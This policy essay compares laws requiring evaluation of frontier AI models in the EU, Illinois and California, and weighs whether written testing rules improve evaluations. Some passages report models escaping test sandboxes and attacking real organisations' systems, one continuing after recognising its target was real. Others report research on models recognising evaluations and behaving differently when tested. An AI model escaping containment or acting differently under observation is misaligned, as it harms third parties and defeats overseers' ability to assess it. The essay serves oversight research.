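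Providers have had duties under Article 55 since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Asked on 11 September about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could even recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly in connection with specific events.

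So far, enforcement has consisted mostly of paperwork. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the date as 1 September and says that more than 30 companies received requests about safety, security and copyright. Such requests can reveal whether a company ran the tests it describes. To learn whether those tests missed something, the Commission would usually have to examine the model. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Independent experts could help, but the unit will have to choose which models to examine closely.

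### State laws on disclosure

California was the first US state to regulate the safety practices of frontier developers in this way. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), signed that September, requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they manage catastrophic risks. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls the law very similar in scope and substance to New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the Illinois law of July 2026, except that Illinois also requires audits. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the California and New York laws generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they identify, evaluate and manage them.

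The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

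From January 2028, a large developer's framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including setting and assessing thresholds for dangerous capabilities, using third parties to assess risks, and incorporating national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". California's law contains the same clause on standards and best practices. The clause gives documents such as NIST's draft and the Frontier Model Forum's reports a small legal role, because developers must say what they do with them, though they don't have to follow any particular one.

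When a large developer in Illinois releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so. The Act has no equivalent of the Code's rules on elicitation, validity or testing time. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The Act therefore prohibits a company from inventing a test result, but not from running a weak test and reporting the result accurately.

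Under these laws, a developer must implement its framework and comply with it. If it promises in the framework to make ten attempts at each task, it is legally required to make them. It can later promise less, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. How much these laws improve evaluations therefore depends on how much each company is willing to promise.

### What an Illinois auditor checks

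Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Neither California's nor New York's law has an equivalent, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the auditor's two main tasks, which are to audit the developer's compliance with the Act and to assess its internal controls for compliance. Internal controls are the arrangements that make staff follow the rules, such as giving a senior manager responsibility and the power to act. The auditor must work in line with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That wording governs how auditors gather and judge evidence, but not how many attempts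 a model gets at a task or whether a benchmark measures what its makers claim.

An audit can show whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to test the model or to decide whether the promised tests were any good. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to checking for biological risk by asking a model 100 multiple-choice questions once, without tools. If the developer does this, compares the score with its own threshold and publishes an accurate summary, an auditor could reasonably find full compliance, even though the test might miss what a determined user could get from the model. If the developer had instead promised a study with human novices and replaced it with the 100 questions without saying so, the auditor should report a material deviation and ask for an explanation.

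The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors substantial power to check whether developers keep their promises. Auditors can see all the materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents, although the developer may require them to read the materials on its premises and restrict their notes. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the findings. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

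An auditor may recommend improvements, but the Act refers to improvements in the developer's "policies and processes for ensuring compliance". Audits could still lead to better tests indirectly. Auditors must have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and such people may notice and mention a poor method. Developers may also take more care if they know an outsider will read their records. The Act requires neither effect, so audits will improve the reliability of reporting more directly than the quality of testing.

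### California's rules for verifiers and auditors

Two California laws signed on 9 September 2026 regulate the people who check AI systems. The enacted text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes the existing Government Operations Agency responsible for setting the rules. The agency must publish its requirements and criteria by 1 January 2028. Reports differ on which body will set the rules, partly because the bill changed in the legislature. An earlier version, described in a California Assembly analysis, would have created an AI Standards and Safety Commission.

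Of the US state laws, SB 813 comes closest to examining the quality of evaluation methods. Under it, an agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Applicants must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, and the agency must consider whether applicants can identify the methods a risk assessment relies on. The agency could reject a verifier that proposed a single outdated benchmark, and it will have procedures to suspend or remove one that later ignores appropriate standards. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

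However, the enacted law does not require developers to hire a verifier or undergo an audit to operate in California. The office of its author, Senator McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". Developers may still have some reason to get an audit, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. Whether a demanding assessment is worth the cost will depend on how judges treat that evidence.

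The companion law applies to auditors. From 1 January 2029, it requires them to join a public register before selling or conducting an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI developer needs to comply with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not review their own work. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, had a major role at the audited company in what is being audited.

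AB 1405 requires auditors, when they register, to describe the basis for any claims they make about the accuracy, reliability or validity of their protocols. This is close to requiring evidence of construct validity, but it applies only to claims the auditor chooses to make. Auditors must also follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Where there are none, this provision requires little, and it will become stricter only as other bodies write them. In their reports, auditors must list what they did not assess and any important gaps in their access, which could stop a client from presenting a narrow check as a full one.

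Senate Bill 53 doesn't require an audit, so the register regulates a service that frontier developers in California don't yet have to buy. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". If she is right, the two laws will already have decided who may do audits, but legislators would still have to decide whether an audit includes testing models.

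### Federal proposals

US federal policy is less settled. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government early access to leading models. On 24 September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills.

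Federal rules could replace parts of the state system. The Illinois General Assembly's text allows state officials to let developers comply by following a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document, if it has substantially equivalent requirements for incident reporting and for independent audits of the developer's risk assessments.

### The main instruments compared

In most of these texts, the developer or evaluator supplies the technical detail of the tests.

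| Instrument | Is it binding? | Testing method | Reporting | Who tests or checks | Who supplies the detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | State-of-the-art protocols, including adversarial testing | Provider documents adversarial testing | Provider | The Code for signatories; harmonised standards later |
| Code of Practice, Appendix 3 | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to help show compliance | Valid, reproducible tests with strong elicitation | Report to the AI Office; public summary where necessary | Provider and outside evaluators, with two exemptions | Provider, subject to the AI Office's judgement |
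| AI Act, Article 92 | Yes | Commission decides | Commission can use its findings in enforcement | Commission, with independent experts if needed | Commission |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Yes | Developer decides | Published framework and risk disclosures | Developer | Developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, with framework and audit duties from 2028 | Developer decides | Framework, release reports and audit reports | Developer tests; independent auditor checks compliance and controls | Developer for tests; auditing standards for audits |
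| California SB 813 | No duty to hire a verifier | Verifier proposes methods when it applies | Verifier reports yearly on its methods | Designated verifier, if a developer hires one | Government Operations Agency sets criteria by 2028; verifier chooses methods |
| California AB 1405 | Yes, for auditors from 2029 | Recognised industry standards, where available | Audit report to the client, including limitations | Registered auditor | Standards bodies and auditors; the agency may add rules |

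## Why might written requirements make evaluations better?

The four main arguments for written requirements are that they could stop competition from driving down the quality of tests, make results comparable, get outside evaluators the access and time they need, and make a developer's duties clear to companies and courts. The evidence consists mostly of defects in current evaluations, and it does not show that written requirements would fix them.

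### A floor under competition

A careful evaluation can take weeks and uses staff and computing power that a company could put into its next product. If customers and governments can't tell a careful evaluation from a quick one, a developer that does the careful one gains little and may release its model after its rivals. A requirement that binds every developer would remove that disadvantage.

Some invented figures illustrate the incentive to test quickly. Suppose two developers can each run a careful test or a quick one. The careful test costs $10 million and takes longer, so a developer that runs one while its rival tests quickly also loses $50 million in sales to the rival. But each careful test is worth $20 million to each developer, because it makes an accident that would discredit the whole industry less likely. Compared with both testing quickly, each developer is 20 + 20 − 10 = $30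 million better off if both test carefully. If only one tests carefully, it is 10 + 50 − 20 = $40 million worse off, and its rival is 50 + 20 = $70 million better off. Each developer is therefore $40 million better off testing quickly, whatever its rival does, so both test quickly and miss the $30 million each would have gained if both had tested carefully.

A fine of more than $40 million for a quick test would reverse the choice if the regulator recognised every quick test. If it recognised only one in ten, the fine would have to exceed $400 million. Illinois can seek at most $1 million for a first violation, while the EU can fine a company with a turnover of $20 billion up to $600 million.

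At present, outsiders often lack the information they need to judge an evaluation. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on leading models, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. Drawing on 25 earlier papers, they listed nine things a report should cover, including its assumptions, who did the testing, what access they had and how the developer chose and paid them. They scored each report on each item from 0 (absent) to 2 (comprehensive).

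The average was 0.86. Reports usually described what the evaluators tested and how, but only 7 of the 20 described the evaluators' access or resources. Three covered selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those mostly discussed the people hired to provide a human baseline. None specified what would make its results out of date, such as further training of the model. The scores measure only disclosure, so a report could get full marks by stating that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why. They support the premise that outsiders can't see the quality of a test, but not the premise that the tests were cheap.

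Staufer and colleagues also read 21 governance frameworks, a mixture of laws, international statements and company policies. Eight required or recommended reporting on the integrity of the process, which includes selection and payment, and two did so for access and resources. One of those two was the EU's, which the researchers judged partly on a draft of the Code of Practice. Access was the item that frameworks mentioned least and reports covered second least. Perhaps evaluators disclose what they are asked to disclose. But AI companies wrote six of the frameworks, so a reluctance to discuss access could also explain both gaps.

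Developers have their own reasons to test well. They use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs, and a missed danger can bring lawsuits and bad publicity. But a company that counted only its own losses would still test too little, because if its model helped someone spread a pathogen, most of the victims would have no connection to the company. Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) called the company's own testing policy insufficient because it relied on decisions by single private companies. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has warned that a commercial and geopolitical race is making AI's risks worse, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

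### Results that can be compared

When developers allow different numbers of attempts, their published scores may not show which model is stronger. Suppose developer A reports that its model completes 30% of a set of hacking tasks with one attempt per task, and developer B reports that its model completes 60% with ten. Depending on how B's successes are spread across the tasks, its model's single-attempt rate could be anywhere from 9% to 60%.

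A shared protocol would fix the number of attempts, the tools and the budget in advance. A regulator could then rank the two models, and neither developer could make its model look safer by choosing a less demanding setup. Developers see some value in this too. In July 2026, when the US government was testing models for cyber risk without a finished testing framework, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote that the experience had shown the need for "a consistent and repeatable approach" (Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*).

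A protocol can also spread one mistake to every developer, and the science may not be ready to support a good protocol. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026, points out that the framework's most important requirements, including comparable transparency reports and outside audits, depend on methods that don't yet exist.

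This objection is stronger against common tests than against common reporting. If A and B both had to publish the number of attempts and the results for each task, readers could work out single-attempt rates, and neither company would have to change its test. Reports currently vary too much for that, even within one company. The four Google DeepMind documents that Staufer and colleagues scored averaged 1.00, 0.67, 0.56 and 1.44. A regulator could also ask for one run under common conditions alongside the developer's best effort to draw out the model's abilities. Both options take time, and Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that fuller reporting could burden small evaluators that already have little time to spare.

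### Access and time for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can test only what a developer lets them access. Charnock and colleagues describe how different levels of access limit these tests. Evaluators without access before release have to test the public product, where safeguards may hide what the model can do and usage limits may keep samples too small. If evaluators can send queries but can't see inside the model, their results depend heavily on which prompts they try. Further access lets them train the model on their own data, which can bring out abilities that prompting misses.

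Better access can also make a test more precise. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. An evaluator who sees only its answers would need to ask about 320 times to estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points (1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7/0.05² ≈ 323). If the developer reveals the probability the model assigns to each answer, and the model answers without reasoning first, the evaluator can get the 30% from a single query.

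Time matters for similar reasons. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, build tools suited to the model or repeat tests that failed. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 had one week. A rushed evaluator may also report a dangerous ability that the model doesn't have, so longer tests can benefit developers too.

Developers mostly grant access voluntarily, so evaluators who want more have little bargaining power. Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten experts, including people who design evaluations and write the reports. Four indicated that evaluators would welcome guidance on timing before the work starts, and the Code of Practice already offers some. Charnock and colleagues suggest that regulators could interpret the word "appropriate" in the Code to mean queries and basic information for a minor update, partial access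 to the model's internals for a large jump in capability, and full access for the most consequential releases.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that giving evaluators access creates risks and practical burdens. An evaluator could use a model's output probabilities to work out its size, misuse a version that never refuses, or carry know-how from one company to another. Supervising outsiders takes staff, and a long test may delay a release. They propose remedies drawn largely from other industries: accounts that expire, logs of everything evaluators do, secure reading rooms, and an employee who handles the evaluators' requests. Evaluators can also study a model's internals through a controlled interface while its weights stay on the developer's servers.

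These answers to the worry about leaks seem reasonable. They are less convincing on another problem the paper raises. A developer may keep changing a model during the 20 business days before release, so that outsiders spend a month testing something the public never uses. Charnock and colleagues also rely on argument and existing practice. They did not test the same evaluators with one week and then with four, so it is hard to say how many more dangers the extra time would reveal.

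Companies often arrange outside tests that no law demands, so outsiders can get proper access even when nobody requires it. A requirement would matter most when a developer is behind schedule and would rather shorten the test than delay the release.

### A duty that staff and courts can point to

Inside a company, the people who run evaluations compete with product teams for engineers, computing power and time. Three of the experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed described tension between the timing of evaluations and commercial pressure to release quickly. A manager who can cite a duty to allow 20 business days plausibly has a better chance of getting them than one who can only say that a longer test would be wise. This is hard to check from outside because so few reports describe the resources that evaluators had.

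Judges also need a standard to apply. If someone harmed by a model sues, a court may have to decide whether the developer tested it carefully enough. Without an accepted written practice, each side can hire experts who disagree about what careful developers do. Four business groups that opposed California's AB 1405 wanted clear standards by which "companies, shareholders, the public, and the courts" could judge auditors' reports, according to the California Assembly's analysis of SB 813, though asking for standards that don't exist can also be a way to delay a law.

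NetChoice, a technology trade group, similarly argued that the Illinois law's requirement for annual audits from January 2028 is impossible to comply with, because neither developers nor the auditing profession can be ready in time. On this view, a legal duty provides no clarity until someone has worked out what it involves. One reply is that few firms will train auditors for a service that nobody has to buy, so a deadline gives them a reason to start. The deadline may still produce poor audits in the first years.

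### Which rule would have prevented the 2026 test failures?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 test runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations.

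The models were doing hacking exercises and had been told they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment. The models mostly mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise, but one continued its attack after recognising that its target was real. Two of the organisations noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records that its first search had missed.

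A useful rule would require someone to try to reach an outside address from every machine before the test, record the result, and watch the network while the test runs. This would probably have exposed the fault before any model did. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet and monitoring the logs live would have helped. A rule that only told evaluators to cut off the internet would not have helped, because both companies believed the environment was already sealed. The International Network's guidance contains advice of this kind, mainly to stop models from looking up answers.

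Requiring an auditor to read a sample of the records would have helped much less. An auditor who picked 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of the six (1 − (1 − 6/141,006)¹⁰⁰⁰).

The connection check would not have stopped OpenAI's models, because they used a flaw nobody knew about, though live monitoring might have limited the damage. The check also would not have applied to a third case, in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. In that case, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes from the misconfigured tests, the evaluators needed limits on what the model could do with its access.

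Some rules that improve measurement make containment more important. Anthropic ran these tests without its usual safeguards to see what the models could do, as good elicitation requires, and says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attacks. A law that required strong elicitation and wider outside access but not containment could therefore make such incidents more likely.

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, a bipartisan group in the US House of Representatives proposed independent security audits by accredited auditors (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). An audit that covered test environments could find a faulty network, but it might miss a fault introduced a week later. OpenAI has proposed that developers promptly notify any organisation whose systems a model breaks into during a test (Lehane, *The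 AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). That would help victims and could prevent repeats, but developers can report only the break-ins they detect.

The incidents support the argument about clarity more than the other three. Neither company stood to gain from attacking strangers' computers, so competition is not an obvious explanation. Both lacked a clear understanding of whether the environment was sealed, which a written duty to check could have given them.

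### Why Anthropic came to favour mandatory testing

In 2023, Anthropic's *Charting a path to AI accountability* asked the US government to require outside red-teaming before release, but only once good testing options were in place. Its 2024 paper was more cautious. Anthropic still expected some form of outside testing to become a legal requirement, with a small set of mandated tests. But it didn't know which tests would be appropriate, and proposed building a prototype of the system and running practice rounds to find out. It warned that a test that was easy to run but inaccurate might achieve nothing. In 2025 the company supported disclosure laws and described its own federal proposal as avoiding locking in technical approaches that might not last.

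In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so an early law could have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. Now, he wrote, "the risks are clearly here". His main example was the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, whose hacking abilities had alarmed the cybersecurity community.

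This is a good reason to want tests urgently, but it doesn't show that the tests have become good enough to mandate. Amodei's essay offers evidence about how dangerous the models are, whereas in 2024 Anthropic wanted evidence about how well a testing system works. In the legislative framework published with the essay, Anthropic (2026) concedes that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". It proposes that developers test their own models and start working with at least one outside evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. It also suggests that an agency could fine a developer or bar further releases if the evaluator had too little time or access, which would strengthen the access argument.

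The test failures a month later exposed a gap in the framework. It would require developers to report stolen model weights, catastrophic harm, injuries from loss of control, and some kinds of deception by a model. Developers would probably not have to report a model that broke into three organisations during a test without injuring anyone.

Other developers have moved the same way. In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. Lehane argued that AI was already speeding up AI research and that frontier developers largely set their own rules. He also endorsed two of four California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, and said that a recent jump in capabilities had led OpenAI to reconsider some of the four. Hassabis prefers to start with a voluntary system. He proposed an industry-funded body that would test models up to 30 days before release, with formal rules to follow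 once the testing proved "effective and robust" (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)). His proposal is close to Anthropic's position in 2024. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised it, according to Peers in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*.

If the floor argument is right, we would expect companies to behave roughly like this. A developer that wants to test carefully, but would be at a disadvantage if it did so alone, would ask for a rule that also binds its rivals. But companies have other motives too. Lehane wants to avoid a patchwork of state laws, and a company that helps to write a rule can steer it towards what it already does. Anthropic's 2024 paper itself warned that AI companies could capture their regulators.

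Evaluators have less obvious reasons to want written requirements, and they have published little about their views. The experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed said people now judge evaluators informally, by reputation and impressions of their work, and that standardised reporting may matter more as the market grows. They also said other evaluators currently use the reports more than policymakers do, because policymakers often lack the time or technical knowledge to read them closely.

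## Why might written requirements make evaluations worse?

A written requirement can lock in a poor test, stay in force after the test it names is outdated, or lead developers to optimize for the test. It can also lead people to believe a model is safe when nobody has checked thoroughly enough, and the companies it is meant to restrain may have helped write it. Most of these objections concern rules about how to run a test. They are weaker against rules about what developers must report or how much access outsiders get.

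### Fixing a method too early

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) argues that regulators have deliberately left evaluation loosely defined. The AI Act and NIST's general framework for managing AI risk both call for evaluation without prescribing how to do it, because methods change so fast that detailed rules would be "both fragile and quickly obsolete". Detailed rules could also make a capable model look weak. For example, if a rule fixed a single layout for a test's instructions, a model trained to expect a different layout might fail badly.

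Errors can remain for a long time even in a respected test. The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark whose problems expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), an update in June 2026 corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the models' rankings stayed similar but their scores rose across the board.

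The errors had therefore made models look weaker than they were. This would have mattered little to a regulator using the old version to rank models, but a regulator using it to decide whether a model had crossed a danger threshold might have cleared one that had. Epoch could publish its corrections as soon as they were ready, whereas a legislature that had written the first version into a statute would have had to amend the law.

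Some parts of the method are settled, however. Tuning prompts on the final test questions inflates the score, and further research is unlikely to overturn that. Leaving evaluators free to choose their methods hasn't produced good ones, since most of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed included no statistical treatment. The immaturity argument is a strong case against writing a particular benchmark, threshold or grading procedure into law, but a weak one against requiring ordinary statistical care.

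### How quickly a test can date

Tier 4 is FrontierMath's hardest problem set, and some of its problems would take a specialist days. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reports that in July 2025, when Tier 4 was new, the best model solved 6.3% of it and most leading models solved none. GPT-5 Pro later solved 13%, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* records, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. That corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private in the corrected version. The corrections explain part of the rise, but scores had already increased sixfold on the original version.

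If a law passed in July 2025 had made Tier 4 the official measure of models' progress in advanced mathematics, the test would have had almost no room fourteen months later to show that a new model was stronger than Astra. Many laws take longer than that to come into force, as the main duties of the Illinois law will.

Starting with a harder test would not have been an easy solution. El Filali and Bedar report that Ofir Press, who created the coding benchmark SWE-bench, recommends that frontier models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark. Frontier models' scores on Tier 4 were in that range when it launched.

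A saturated test still has uses. An old benchmark may work well if a regulator wants to know whether a small, cheap model has reached a level of ability that the largest models passed a year ago. A near-perfect score is also the goal when testing a safeguard, such as a filter that should block every request for help with a nerve agent, although attackers may find new ways around the filter that the old test doesn't include. Outdated tests are most harmful when evaluators need to compare the strongest models or find the upper limit of what a model can do. A law can also avoid naming a test, but this leaves more to judgement.

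### When a measure becomes a target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. A test score is informative because more capable models usually score higher. But a developer rewarded for the score will look for the easiest way to raise it, which may do little to improve the model's ability.

Suppose a developer can spend $1 million on general training data, which raises both the model's test score and its real ability by 3 points. It could instead spend the money on data that closely resembles the test, which raises the score by 8 points and ability by 1. A developer judged on the score will buy the second kind, and readers who assume that ability rose as much as the score will overestimate the improvement by 7 points.

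The most direct way to score well on a required test is to train on it. *NitiBench+* (2026), a paper on a Thai legal benchmark, cites a study in which researchers wrote a private test to match a public arithmetic test and found that several families of models scored up to 13% lower on the private one. Memorised answers are only one possible explanation for such a gap. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that developers may legitimately train a model on the type of task in a test, which favours skills that suit the test's format, or that the private questions may require a different mix of skills.

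OpenAI's results on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, show how misleading a familiar test can be. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the models might have seen old flaws in training, OpenAI built another version from flaws of the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. The newer flaws may also have been harder, so prior exposure may not explain the whole drop in scores. But a regulator who looked only at the old test would have seen the success rate rise by about a quarter, when it rose sevenfold on the newer flaws.

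Companies can also choose favourable settings or results. *NitiBench+* cites an audit of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, which found that companies tested dozens of private variants and published the best. This inflates the published score even if the variants are equally good. For example, if 20 variants have the same true score and each result has an independent standard error of 5 points, the best result will be about 9 points too high on average. Keeping the questions secret would not prevent this. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) argues that closed benchmarks delay overfitting but still let companies try versions privately and disclose the best.

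Developers can also neglect whatever the test doesn't cover. UK AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area is weak evidence of how the model would perform in others. A company required to test only whether its model can find flaws in websites might give little attention to attacks on industrial equipment.

On required safety tests, developers would often want low scores. High scores in mathematics help sell a model, but a developer seeking permission to release one wants it to score low on help with biological weapons. The developer could lower that score by training the model to refuse the known questions, allowing it few attempts or giving it poor tools. The arithmetic and Chatbot Arena findings concern inflated scores, so they show that developers respond to measures but not how far they would go to lower a score. Car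 makers are a closer comparison, because they knew the conditions of their legally required tests in advance.

Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and some tests have stayed reliable. *GIM* (2026) compared 47 model configurations' scores on the public and private parts of a new benchmark and found a correlation of about 0.97. No model stood out as doing better on the public part. However, developers had had little time to train on the benchmark, and no law rewarded them for doing so.

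OpenAI had a better opportunity with FrontierMath, because it funded the benchmark and has access to much of it. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has all the problems in the easier tiers but not all the solutions. On those tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, where Epoch held out 20 of the original 48 problems entirely, the model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI has and 55% of those it doesn't. Neither difference was statistically significant. The results show no sign of a large advantage from this access, but the samples are too small to rule out a modest one.

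Comparing scores on matched public and private questions can catch some gaming, but not all of it, because training on a test's format could raise both scores. Developers already compete on benchmarks that no law requires, so the effect of a legal test on gaming depends on how much it would add to the existing pressure to score well.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may respond to being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell an evaluation from ordinary use in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 413 records of evaluations and 333 of real use, including chats and coding sessions. For each record they showed a model, they asked up to five questions, such as whether the exchange seemed to serve a practical task or to measure performance. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

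The researchers then calculated the chance that a randomly chosen evaluation would get a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found signs of the same distinction inside six models. A simple statistical classifier could tell test prompts from deployment prompts using the models' internal activity.

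Neither result shows that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked directly, but a model at work may never consider whether it is being tested. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. The experiment shows that such a difference is possible, but the researchers created it deliberately. The same paper cites a 2026 finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they remark that they are being tested. It also cites work finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

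A fixed public protocol could make it easier for models to recognise tests. Its wording would spread through papers and online discussions, and later models trained on those texts would learn what an official test looks like. But Li and colleagues did not compare public tests with private ones, or fixed wording with varied wording, so it is unknown whether publication itself adds much. Models may recognise tests mainly because the tasks are artificial, in which case a secret test with equally artificial tasks would be just as recognisable.

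Their work does measure a different problem with fixed protocols, which is that questions chosen for one model may work less well on others. Needham and colleagues had earlier selected five questions that worked well and cheaply with GPT-4.1, then used them on every model. When Li and colleagues chose questions separately for each model, the recognition score rose by up to 0.08, though GPT-5.4's barely rose. Evaluators following a code that had adopted the original five questions in 2025 would have underestimated some later models' ability to spot a test.

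A law that required a score by a certain date could also force evaluators to report a number they didn't trust. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Li and colleagues suggest that developers report how recognisable a test is alongside its results, which would warn readers without dictating the test.

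### What people infer from a pass

A model that passes a required test may still be dangerous. Suppose 10% of new models have a dangerous ability, and a required test catches 60% of those and never fails a safe one. Of every 1,000 models, 940 will pass, and 40 of these will be dangerous. A pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 4.3%, which is useful, but a buyer who takes it to mean the model is safe will be wrong about one time in 23.

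Official approval may encourage that mistake. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, warned in a letter opposing California's SB 813 that a state designation can itself "convey credibility to customers, courts, and the public", even if the verifiers' skills vary greatly. The enacted law requires the agency to publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system, but few customers are likely to read it.

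Required tests may also displace better work. Suppose a developer's experts would catch 80% of dangerous models by exploring freely. If the developer relies on their work alone, about 2.2% of the models that pass are dangerous. If the required test replaces their work, the figure is 4.3%. If the developer does both, and the two methods' misses are independent, it falls to 0.9%. The requirement can therefore roughly double the share of passing models that are dangerous or more than halve it, depending on whether the developer reassigns its experts to the required test or adds staff to run it.

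Open-ended work can find things that fixed tests miss. On ExploitGym, another test of turning known flaws into attacks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 42.4% of the time. OpenAI says experts found, in assessments they led, that the model could also use previously unknown flaws to run its own code in hardened browsers. That is a different and more worrying finding than a moderate score. UK AISI uses a form of red-teaming in which experts give a model a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far it gets. Such a search is hard to write down in advance because its value lies in following up surprises.

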